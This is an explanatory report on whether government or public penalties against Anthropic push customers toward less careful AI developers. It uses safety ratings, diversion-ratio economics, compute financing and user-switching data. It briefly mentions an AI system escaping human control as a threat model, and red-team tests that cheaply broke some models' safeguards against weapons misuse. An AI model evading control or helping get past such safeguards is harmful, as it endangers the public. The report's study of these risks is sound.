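# Does penalizing a safety-focused AI developer shift market share to less careful competitors?

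## The claim, and what counts as a careful developer

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. They differ in how much they spend on preventing harm and in what they let customers do with their products. When a government or a public campaign penalizes one of these companies and spares the others, some of its customers may move to a rival. If that rival takes fewer precautions, the penalty could increase the overall risk from AI. This became a practical concern in 2026, when the US government acted twice against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as focused on safety.

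In this argument, a *penalty* is any burden that falls more heavily on one developer than on its rivals, even if nobody meant it as punishment. A *careful developer* is one that spends more on preventing harm, or accepts more limits on its products, than its rivals do. This standard is relative, so a company can meet it with precautions that most experts find inadequate.

The claim has five steps:

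1. The penalty costs the careful developer business.
2. That business goes to rival developers and does not simply vanish.
3. The rivals that receive it are less careful.
4. Neither the penalized developer nor its rivals change their conduct enough to offset the shift.
5. Total risk therefore rises.

Each of the first four can fail on its own. A developer with more demand than computing power can lose a contract and sell the freed capacity to another customer. Customers can go without, or move to a company that is just as careful. A penalty can also scare rivals into taking more care. A large loss to a slightly less careful rival may add no more risk than a small loss to a reckless one. Penalized companies in any industry have a motive to make this argument, because it presents their lost sales as a public danger.

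### An argument about pausing

The best-known statement of the underlying idea comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the introduction to version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic imagines one developer pausing to put safety measures in place while others keep training and deploying systems without strong ones. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the companies that had paused could no longer do safety research or work for the public good. It concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

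The passage justified a change of policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had until then promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put the reasoning more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026): "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic kept the passage almost word for word in a later version of the policy.

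An appendix to the same document describes two situations in which the argument stops applying and Anthropic promises to delay development as needed. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The worry that the weakest developers will set the pace therefore depends on there being weak developers near the front. If a decision to go ahead rests heavily on the claim that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must both explicitly approve it.

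Other developers reason in a similar way to Anthropic. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all voiced support for a slowdown or pause, but only one that binds well-resourced rivals in several countries at once. Contrary to Anthropic, the reviewers concluded that if every framework allows that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices", each company can use another's exemption to justify its own, and standards fall everywhere even if no company is reckless.

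On either reading, Anthropic's argument is about pausing, and applying it to penalties takes a further step. A developer that pauses stops training new models, while one that loses a contract or a market usually keeps training them with somewhat less money. The claim about penalties also depends mainly on customers moving to competitors, whereas the idea that the weakest developers would set the pace doesn't require any customers to move. Unlike a voluntary pause, penalties can keep a dangerous product off the market, and other companies learn from them which behavior loses money. That lesson might make rivals more careful if the penalty followed an accident, or less careful if it followed a refusal to remove a safeguard. Anthropic's point about safety research applies best to penalties, because lost revenue can shrink a research budget whatever the reason for the loss.

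### Four kinds of penalty

Rules are the most familiar kind of penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework. An export order restricts a product on national security grounds, typically by limiting who may receive it abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. That request narrowed the difference in how the government treated the two companies.

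A procurement ban stops a government body, and sometimes its contractors, from buying a developer's products. The leading case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. A developer's reputation can be damaged without any legal act, when customers, recruits and investors hear that it is untrustworthy. For example, in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

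A rule that applies to everyone can still be a penalty in this sense if compliance costs one company more than another. Sometimes the less careful company bears the higher cost, contrary to what critics of regulation fear. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that already pays for outside audits has little left to do, so this type of rule puts the largest burden on the companies that have done least.

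### How outsiders rate developers

Finding out whether lost business goes to less careful companies requires a measure of care. The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest one. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents and survey answers about nine companies, up to 3 June, and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades by domain, each weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers (A+ is 4.3, F is 0) and averaged them across reviewers, then across domains.

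Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated only the safety frameworks of twelve developers. In these documents, a company sets out how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria borrowed from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The table lists both ratings beside the scores from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

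| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 | no framework |
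| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 | no framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | not graded | no framework |

The claim about penalties depends more on the gaps between developers' scores than on their ranking. A customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI moves 0.38 points down the index, and one who leaves for xAI moves 2.01, so the same penalty could do very different amounts of damage depending on where customers go. Nobody has shown how much harm a grade point corresponds to, so the figures indicate little more than direction. Scores in the lower half of the index have also fallen since December. Some of that decline may come from changes in measurement, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and, for the first time, xAI did not answer the survey.

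Both ratings rely on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Companies get credit on one of its indicators for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, neither of which makes a product safer by itself. Stelling and colleagues scored promises at face value, although they point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share in its framework. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 change. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third among the twelve with 24%.

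The ratings are also not fully independent of each other, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks. That both put Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two independent ratings would be. The reasons for their differences are usually clear. Stelling and colleagues rate Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework spells out threat scenarios and monitoring, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

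Tests of the models measure safeguards directly instead of relying on companies' promises. The research organization FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, even though Google ranks third in the index and xAI seventh. Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests AI models, also found a gap between Google and OpenAI in models released in November 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attack gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

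Some customers will leave for companies that neither rating covers, including makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The testing company Arena collected 735 requests from real conversations that a model ought to refuse, involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in an isolated test environment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reported that the models complied about 15% of the time on average, but the rates varied widely. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Releasing a model's weights is therefore not a reliable sign that a developer is careless. Arena has not yet tested closed models such as Claude, so we cannot use its figures to work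 out how much more often a departing Claude customer's new model would comply with such requests.

### Three meanings of carefulness

People disagree about how to rank developers by carefulness, including whether Anthropic belongs at the top. Some of the disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using "careful" to mean different things, since a company can be ahead in one sense and behind in another.

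The ratings mostly measure technical safety work, such as research on controlling AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards that resist attack. By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI are close. The index's reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead on risk assessment because it tests for a broader set of risks and works with more outside testers. Both companies' safeguards held in FAR.AI's test. Business that moves from one to the other would therefore not obviously go to a less careful developer.

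Developers can also be compared by the limits they place on use. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whereas xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute, has committed itself to military deployment "without ideological constraints". This difference seems clearly to favor Anthropic, but reviewers for the institute's index criticized the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke none of the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Someone who objects to all military work would rank Anthropic below a developer that does none, however little safety research that developer publishes. The index is of limited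 help in this comparison because military use is one of nine indicators in a single domain, and the reviewers explicitly weighed it only in Anthropic's case.

The leading companies are hardest to distinguish by their willingness to slow down. All four of the top-rated companies have weakened their promises to pause, so a customer who switches between them gains or loses little in this respect. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best grade of the nine companies, because it remains the most detailed.

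Developers have also weakened commitments other than those to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes clearly. Anthropic discloses its changes better than most, publishing marked-up copies of nearly all its recent revisions, while xAI has published no account of any of its four. However, a developer can be open about its revisions and still weaken its commitments. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently, which is a concern in a study that compares Anthropic, Claude's developer, with its rivals.

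Which meaning of "careful" matters depends on the harm. For help with biological weapons, the strength of a model's safeguards matters more than the company's views on military contracts. For autonomous weapons, it is nearly the reverse. If a defense agency drops Anthropic and buys from a developer that accepts the uses Anthropic refused, the business has moved to a less careful supplier in the sense at issue in the dispute, even if the new supplier's safeguards against misuse are just as good.

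## How to calculate the effect of lost customers on total harm

Economists who study mergers have a standard measure of where a company's lost sales go, called the *diversion ratio*. The Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines it as the fraction of unit sales lost by one product that would go to a second product if the first became more expensive or otherwise less attractive. If Anthropic lost 100 sales and OpenAI picked up 30 of them, the diversion ratio from Anthropic to OpenAI would be 30%. Adding the ratios for all rivals gives the *recapture rate*, the fraction of lost sales that go to any rival.

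The rest goes to the *outside option*. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines this as buying none of the products under study, so the ratios for all rivals and the outside option add up to 100%. What counts as "outside" depends on which products the analyst includes. A company that drops Claude might go back to doing the work by hand, or it might download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Neither choice shows up in any developer's sales, but only the first ends the company's use of AI for that work. The calculations below therefore treat open-weight models as a rival, whoever runs them.

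Diversion ratios are based on units rather than revenue, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites mid-2025 prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the pieces of text used to measure usage), and open models cost $0.23. At those prices, a customer who moved an unchanged workload from a closed model to an open one would spend 88% less. Revenue figures alone would make most of that business appear lost, even though all of the usage had moved to the open model.

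### The accounting identity

Let q be the amount of use a developer's products get, and h the expected harm from one unit of that use. Total harm, H, is q × h added up over all developers. A penalty changes it by

> ΔH = Σ (Δq × h) + Σ (q × Δh)

where Δ means "change in" and Σ means "add up over all developers". The first sum is the effect of substitution: usage moves between developers whose harm per unit differs. The second is the effect of changed conduct, when developers become more or less careful with the usage they have. The equation is exact if h in the first sum is the harm per unit before the penalty and q in the second is the usage after it.

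This calculation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever happens. It is useful because anyone who claims a penalty backfired has to supply the numbers. The changes are measured against what would have happened without the penalty, which nobody observes. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the June export order. Growth that fast could hide a large loss of customers, so rising revenue does not prove that a penalty drove no customers away.

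The identity also leaves out the benefits of AI. When usage disappears, H falls, even if that usage was helping a hospital schedule operations. A fall in H is therefore only part of the case for a penalty.

### A worked example

The following market is invented. Developer A is careful, B is nearly as careful, C is much less careful, and D stands for open-weight models. A's harm per unit is set at 1.

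| Developer | Usage | Harm per unit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| B | 35 | 1.2 | 42 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 167 |

Suppose a penalty reduces A's usage by 10 points, which removes 10 units of harm, and all of that usage goes to rivals in proportion to their existing shares. B gains 5.8 points, C gains 2.5 and D gains 1.7. At their rates of harm, these gains add 7.0, 7.5 and 6.7 units, or 21.2 in all, so total harm rises by about 11.2 units, or nearly 7%. B receives more than half of the usage A loses but accounts for only a third of the 21.2 units.

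If all 10 points go to B instead, they cause 12 units of harm, up from 10. Total harm rises by 2 units, just over 1%. The size of the penalty and each developer's level of care are the same in both cases, but the increase in harm differs by a factor of more than five.

Some of the lost usage will probably vanish. Call the fraction that does v, and call the average harm per unit at the developers that receive the rest h̄. Each point A loses then changes total harm by (1 − v) × h̄ − 1, which is zero when

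> v = 1 − 1/h̄

With proportional diversion, h̄ is about 2.12, so harm falls only if more than about 53% of the lost usage disappears. If all the usage that stays in the market goes to B, h̄ is 1.2 and the threshold is about 17%. Neither threshold depends on how much usage is lost, so a bigger penalty makes the rise or fall in harm larger but doesn't change which one occurs.

Changes in developers' conduct can easily outweigh the effect of customers moving. In the proportional case, the four developers would cancel the rise in harm if each cut its harm per unit by about 6%, perhaps because the penalty frightened them. In the case where everything goes to B, A still has 30 points of usage, so if losing the business led A to relax its precautions and its harm per unit rose from 1 to 1.07, the total increase would double.

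Shortages of computing power can change the result. If A had a queue of customers who were using no AI while they waited, it could sell the freed capacity to them. Its usage would stay at 40 while its rivals gained 10 points, and with proportional diversion harm would rise by 21.2 units because more AI would be in use overall. But if the rivals are also short of chips, they can take on A's former customers only by turning others away. If those others move to A, the developers have swapped customers and total harm does not change.

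### When customers don't split in proportion

The proportional split follows from the *logit* model, the simplest standard model of consumer choice. In that model, each product has an appeal V that is the same for everyone, and each customer adds a random personal taste for each product, unrelated to their taste for the others. Customers pick the product with the highest sum. With the usual assumption about how the random part is distributed, a product's share is proportional to e raised to the power V. Making A worse lowers A's share but doesn't change the ratio of B's share to C's, which depends only on the appeal of B and C. The customers who leave A therefore split between B and C in the ratio of those products' existing shares. To get the diversion ratio from A to B, we divide B's share by the combined share of all products other than A, which gives 35/60, or 58%.

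The weak point is the assumption that a customer's tastes for different products are unrelated. Someone who chose A because it writes good software will probably want another model that does, and may not care how many people use C for conversation. Conlon and Mortimer illustrate this with car sales data, in which the people most likely to buy a Honda Accord were also more likely than others to buy a Toyota Camry. A common fix is the *nested logit*, which sorts products into groups and lets customers switch more readily within a group than between groups.

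In a New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) fitted such a model to 27 weeks of usage, with open and proprietary LLMs as the two groups. When a product's price changed, the percentage change in demand was about 14.9 times as large for other products in its group as for products in the other group. If B and C are proprietary like A, and that ratio applies to the invented market, D's share of the diverted business falls from 17% to about 1%. The table compares this with the other cases, including the worst case, in which all the diverted business goes to D.

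| Where the 10 points go | To B | To C | To D | Change in harm if none vanishes | Fraction that must vanish for harm to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to shares | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | +11.2 | 53% |
| Mostly to closed models, using Lisk's ratio | 6.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | +7.7 | 44% |
| All to B | 10 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 17% |
| All to D | 0 | 0 | 10 | +30 | 75% |

Close substitution helps here only because the closest substitutes are fairly careful. Within the closed group, Lisk's model still divides customers by market share, and xAI, which ranks near the bottom of the safety ratings, was among the three largest providers in his data. If C were the product most like A, it would gain more than its proportional share of A's lost customers, making the outcome worse than under proportional diversion.

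The outside option is harder to estimate, and whether the penalty raises or lowers total harm depends on it. Lisk could not observe how many potential customers used no model on OpenRouter, so he assumed that they were half of the market and tested other values. His main finding held when he lowered the figure to a third, but his model became unstable when he raised it much above half. Lisk considers both a third and a half reasonable, and either can be put into the simple logit for the invented market. If non-users make up a third of potential usage, 45% of A's lost business leaves the market and harm rises by about 1.5 units. If they make up half, 62.5% leaves and harm falls by about 2 units.

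Conlon and Mortimer's car data suggest that the simple logit overstates how many customers stop buying altogether. Often more than nine in ten households in that market bought no car in a given year, so proportional diversion assigns nearly everyone who abandons a car model to the outside option. When households were allowed to differ in how much they minded high prices, the estimated share of those leaving after a price rise who bought nothing fell from about 89% to about 20%. People who buy cars mostly want a car, and nobody has shown that companies that have built their work around AI are similarly committed to using it. If they are, little usage will vanish and the thresholds above will be hard to reach.

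Diversion ratios measured after one kind of penalty are a poor guide to another, because different penalties drive out different customers. In the car data, about 15% of departing customers bought nothing when a model got slightly worse or disappeared, compared with the 20% after a price rise. Conlon and Mortimer explain that each person's ranking of the alternatives stays the same, but a price rise mainly drives out buyers on low incomes, who are more inclined to buy nothing. By the same reasoning, a costly rule that raises A's prices would mostly drive out customers who care about price, and cheap open-weight models would probably get a larger share of them than usual. An export order that removes the product drives out everyone it covers, including people who would have paid almost anything to stay. A campaign against a company's reputation drives out people who care about reputation,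 and they seem unlikely to pick C.

### Harm that grows with usage

Measuring harm per unit of use makes the most sense for accidents and everyday misuse. An AI agent that sometimes deletes customers' files will do so more often as more people use it. If a less careful developer's agents do this three times as often per task, moving a thousand tasks to them triples the expected number of deletions in those tasks.

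This calculation works less well for deliberate misuse. A bank that moves its customer service from A to C does not add to the number of people trying to make bioweapons with C, so C's average harm per unit overstates the harm from that move. The dangerous users are few, and they can already choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of two leading models, so an attacker does not need Anthropic to lose a contract before finding a model to misuse. This type of harm depends more on how capable the best poorly guarded model is than on market shares. A penalty increases this harm if it pushes out would-be attackers whom A would have refused and who would not otherwise have looked elsewhere, or if the diverted money helps a careless developer build a more capable model.

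### Harm that depends on who is ahead

The calculation is different if the harm comes from a single very capable model, however few customers it has. Some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as a system that escapes human control, might happen this way. The risk then depends on which developer builds the model and with what precautions. It equals each developer's chance of building it first multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, added up over developers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if A is first and 15% if C is. A penalty that lowers A's chance of being first by two percentage points and raises C's by the same amount would raise the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points.

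Lost customers affect this sum only through a chain of causes that You and Bye describe as a loop: better AI brings in more revenue, revenue and the investment it attracts pay for more computing power, or *compute*, and compute produces better AI. Each step only partly determines the next.

In the short run, a developer's compute depends only loosely on its revenue because investors pay for so much. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which gain from selling chips, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion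 and still had $131 billion on hand.

Contracts also keep a developer's compute from falling as soon as customers leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, much of which it must pay for however little its customers use. Most of those customers can leave at short notice. In the first months after a penalty, Anthropic would therefore keep its chips and could use the ones that had served the lost customers for research.

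According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. As a rough estimate, losing a quarter of its business, as A does in the invented market, would have reduced its revenue by about $4.1 billion and freed about $0.6 billion worth of serving capacity. The difference of $3.5 billion is more than a third of what it spent on research and development compute, but under 3% of its cash on hand. Anthropic could have covered it for a while without cutting anything, provided that investors didn't lose confidence.

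A penalty could cost Anthropic more than the business of the customers it drives away, because lenders might also raise their rates. Epoch AI says lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would handle a change in regulation, among other things, and would normally charge more for that uncertainty. They charged 8.5% on $4.5 billion of debt that Broadcom did not guarantee and that ranked behind the rest for repayment, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. A government action that made Anthropic's future less certain could therefore raise its borrowing costs before any customers left. Its long compute contracts would then become a burden, because a company that can't reduce its compute bill has to find savings elsewhere, possibly in safety research.

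The same added revenue would matter more to some rivals than to others. You and Bye report that, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company devoted mainly to developing AI models was earning under $1 billion a year when last measured. A tenth of the business in the estimate above would be worth about $800 million a year at Anthropic's prices, enough to transform any of them. Google's AI lab depends much less on its sales because it can draw on its parent company, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing from new users because many other companies host those models, as Fradkin notes in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). D, the worst destination in the usage calculation, could therefore be among the least important in this one.

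Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centers and part of another. If a penalty forced Anthropic to give up that lease, xAI would lose that income but regain computing capacity, including the equivalent of about 300,000 high-end chips from the fully rented data center alone. It isn't clear whether that would help or hurt xAI's own models.

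The link from compute to capability is stronger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. But returns diminish, with ten times the compute adding an estimated 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer on a broad academic test. If Anthropic had cut research compute by the whole $3.5 billion shortfall, and training runs had shrunk to match, a model's score would have fallen from 50% to about 46%. The data stop before the latest generation of models, and the paper calculated compute from model size and the amount of training text, so the figure may not apply to systems that owe much of their ability to later reinforcement learning.

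In a race, delay may be the more useful measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with 36% less to spend reaches any given budget about four months late. Four months is close to the upper limit for a developer that loses a quarter of its business, because the estimate assumes that investors cover none of the shortfall. It is still a long delay, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about that much. A much smaller delay could change which of two nearly level developers is ahead, while a developer with a year's lead could lose four months and still be ahead. Rivals may also speed up or slow down as the gap changes, which race models are meant to predict.

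Developers behind the frontier depend less on money than the leaders do. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got the same performance with as little as one sixty-first of the compute others needed. A careless developer behind the frontier can therefore catch up through better technique without winning any of the careful developer's customers, and taking customers away from the careless developer would not reliably hold it back.

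## How users switch between AI providers

Where a penalized developer's customers go depends partly on their existing arrangements. A company that already pays two AI providers can quickly move work from one to the other, while one that has built and tested a product around a single model needs much more work to switch. Most of the evidence on switching comes from ordinary times, when customers move because a rival has released a better model or cut its price. A penalty is different because it also pushes out customers who were content with their provider.

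### What happens when a new model comes out

Fradkin used OpenRouter data to see how demand shifted when developers released new models. He collected the daily usage of 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and compared the usage of each new model's likely competitors before and after its release. If customers were leaving those competitors for the new model, the competitors' usage should have dropped as the new model's usage rose. The method works only if nothing else important happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, and if the release itself didn't bring users to OpenRouter or drive them away.

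Usage of all three models Fradkin studied jumped at release and leveled off within a few weeks, but the new usage came from different sources. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly declined, while use of DeepSeek's models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released on 5 February, soon overtook every model in its comparison group, but none of them lost usage. Fradkin interprets this as a large expansion of the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not visibly take users from rivals either, although the version he observed was free and Google limited its use.

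*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to December 2025 and found the same pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet, which took usage mainly from Claude 3.7. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that xAI released in August, caused no immediate drop in the use of other models. But it brought so much new usage that xAI took a substantial part of Google's and Anthropic's market share, so a developer can evidently lose share without losing customers.

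Model releases are only a rough guide to how users would respond to a penalty. Claude users moved readily to the next Claude, so a restriction on one model might send many of them to the same developer's other models. The release data don't show where they would go if they lost access to every Claude model, but there is a worrying hint in the data on programming, which accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues report that programmers widely preferred Anthropic's models until Grok Code Fast 1 appeared, so a plausible alternative to Claude for the platform's most common type of work came from a developer near the bottom of the safety ratings.

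### How demand responds to price

Some penalties raise a developer's costs, and so its prices. Economists measure buyers' response with the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11, meaning that a 10% higher price goes with about 11% less usage.

That estimate comes from open-weight models, which many companies host at different prices. Because the hosts offer the same model, differences in the model's quality can't explain why one host attracts more usage. The researchers could not make this comparison for Claude or GPT because closed models cost almost the same wherever they are sold. The estimate therefore measures how readily customers change hosts while keeping the same model. It provides little evidence of how readily they would change developers, which is the choice a penalty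 creates. Some of the measured switching may also be automatic, since OpenRouter's software chooses hosts for customers partly based on price.

Comparing prices across developers is harder because better models tend to cost more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more, and concluded that demand responds weakly to price. But an expensive model can be as popular as a cheap one because it is better, and still lose many customers if its price rises. Allowing for differences between models substantially changed Demirer and colleagues' estimate, which was only −0.55 beforehand. A penalty that raised one developer's prices could therefore reduce its usage far more than the comparison in *State of AI* suggests.

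Some customers stay with a model that looks like a poor deal. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Without its extended reasoning mode, Claude scored 60.4% on a coding test, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Claude still had more usage. Fradkin suggests that it may have had qualities the test missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. Customers this loyal would probably accept a small price rise.

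### People who use several assistants

Using several providers at once, or *multi-homing*, makes it easier to leave any one of them. Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025 (*Beyond Benchmarks*, March 2026). Of the 237 people in their main sample, 170 gave complete answers about their use. Among those 170, 82.4% had actively used two or more assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Because the question covered six months, these figures include people who switched from one assistant to another and never used both in the same week.

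The survey also asked users of each assistant whether they had switched to it from a different main assistant. Eight of 19 Mistral users had done so (42.1%), as had 14 of 45 Claude users (31.1%) and 12 of 139 ChatGPT users (8.6%). Eleven of the 14 who switched to Claude came from ChatGPT. These rates cover only arrivals, so they don't show what fraction of Claude's users left or where most of them went. Unusually, half of the people who switched to DeepSeek came from Claude or Gemini.

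A question about a hypothetical 25% price increase better approximates the effect of a penalty. The percentages below are for people who already paid for ChatGPT or Claude.

| Response to a 25% price increase | ChatGPT (69 people) | Claude (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% | 5.6% |

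About 42% of those who would leave ChatGPT altogether would stop using AI, compared with 20% (one person out of five) for Claude. Both figures lie between the 17% and 53% thresholds from the invented market, so whether total harm rose would depend on where the remaining customers went. This is closer to an illustration than an estimate, because so few people answered and the question was about what they might do.

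Dissatisfaction would not keep users away from less careful developers either. On a five-point satisfaction scale, Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each averaged 3.78. DeepSeek gets an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Some users want fewer restrictions. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, and refusals and other filtering were the second most common complaint about AI assistants overall.

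Awan and colleagues surveyed mostly enthusiasts. They recruited through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% of respondents used AI daily. Casual users probably try fewer assistants and may be more likely to stay with one out of habit. Among the ChatGPT users surveyed, 71.9% had started with ChatGPT, and they gave it an average rating of 4.16, compared with 2.82 from people who had started with another assistant.

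### What makes switching cheap or costly

For a consumer, switching can be as simple as opening another website, since most assistants have a free version. Consumers mainly lose what the old assistant has stored, such as past conversations and personal preferences. They may have more to lose in future, because long-term memory across conversations was the second most requested feature in Awan and colleagues' survey.

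Businesses can often switch AI providers with little technical work. Many hosts accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a program written for one service may need few changes to work with another. OpenRouter also lets customers name a fallback model for when their first choice is unavailable. If an order suddenly took a model offline, software could automatically send those customers' requests to the fallback. The large cloud companies sell several developers' models, so a firm that buys Claude through Microsoft or Amazon could move to Grok and keep the same supplier.

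Checking that the new model does the job can take much more effort. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined requests made to open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service run by their employer. Older DeepSeek and Alibaba models stayed in use after newer ones came out. The researchers suggest a plausible reason is that companies keep a model once they have tested it and adjusted their prompts to suit it, although their data can't confirm this. They also warn that a host may advertise a compatible interface but return the wrong error codes or reject certain settings, which can break a customer's software. Moving to another developer's model adds the risk that the answers themselves will change.

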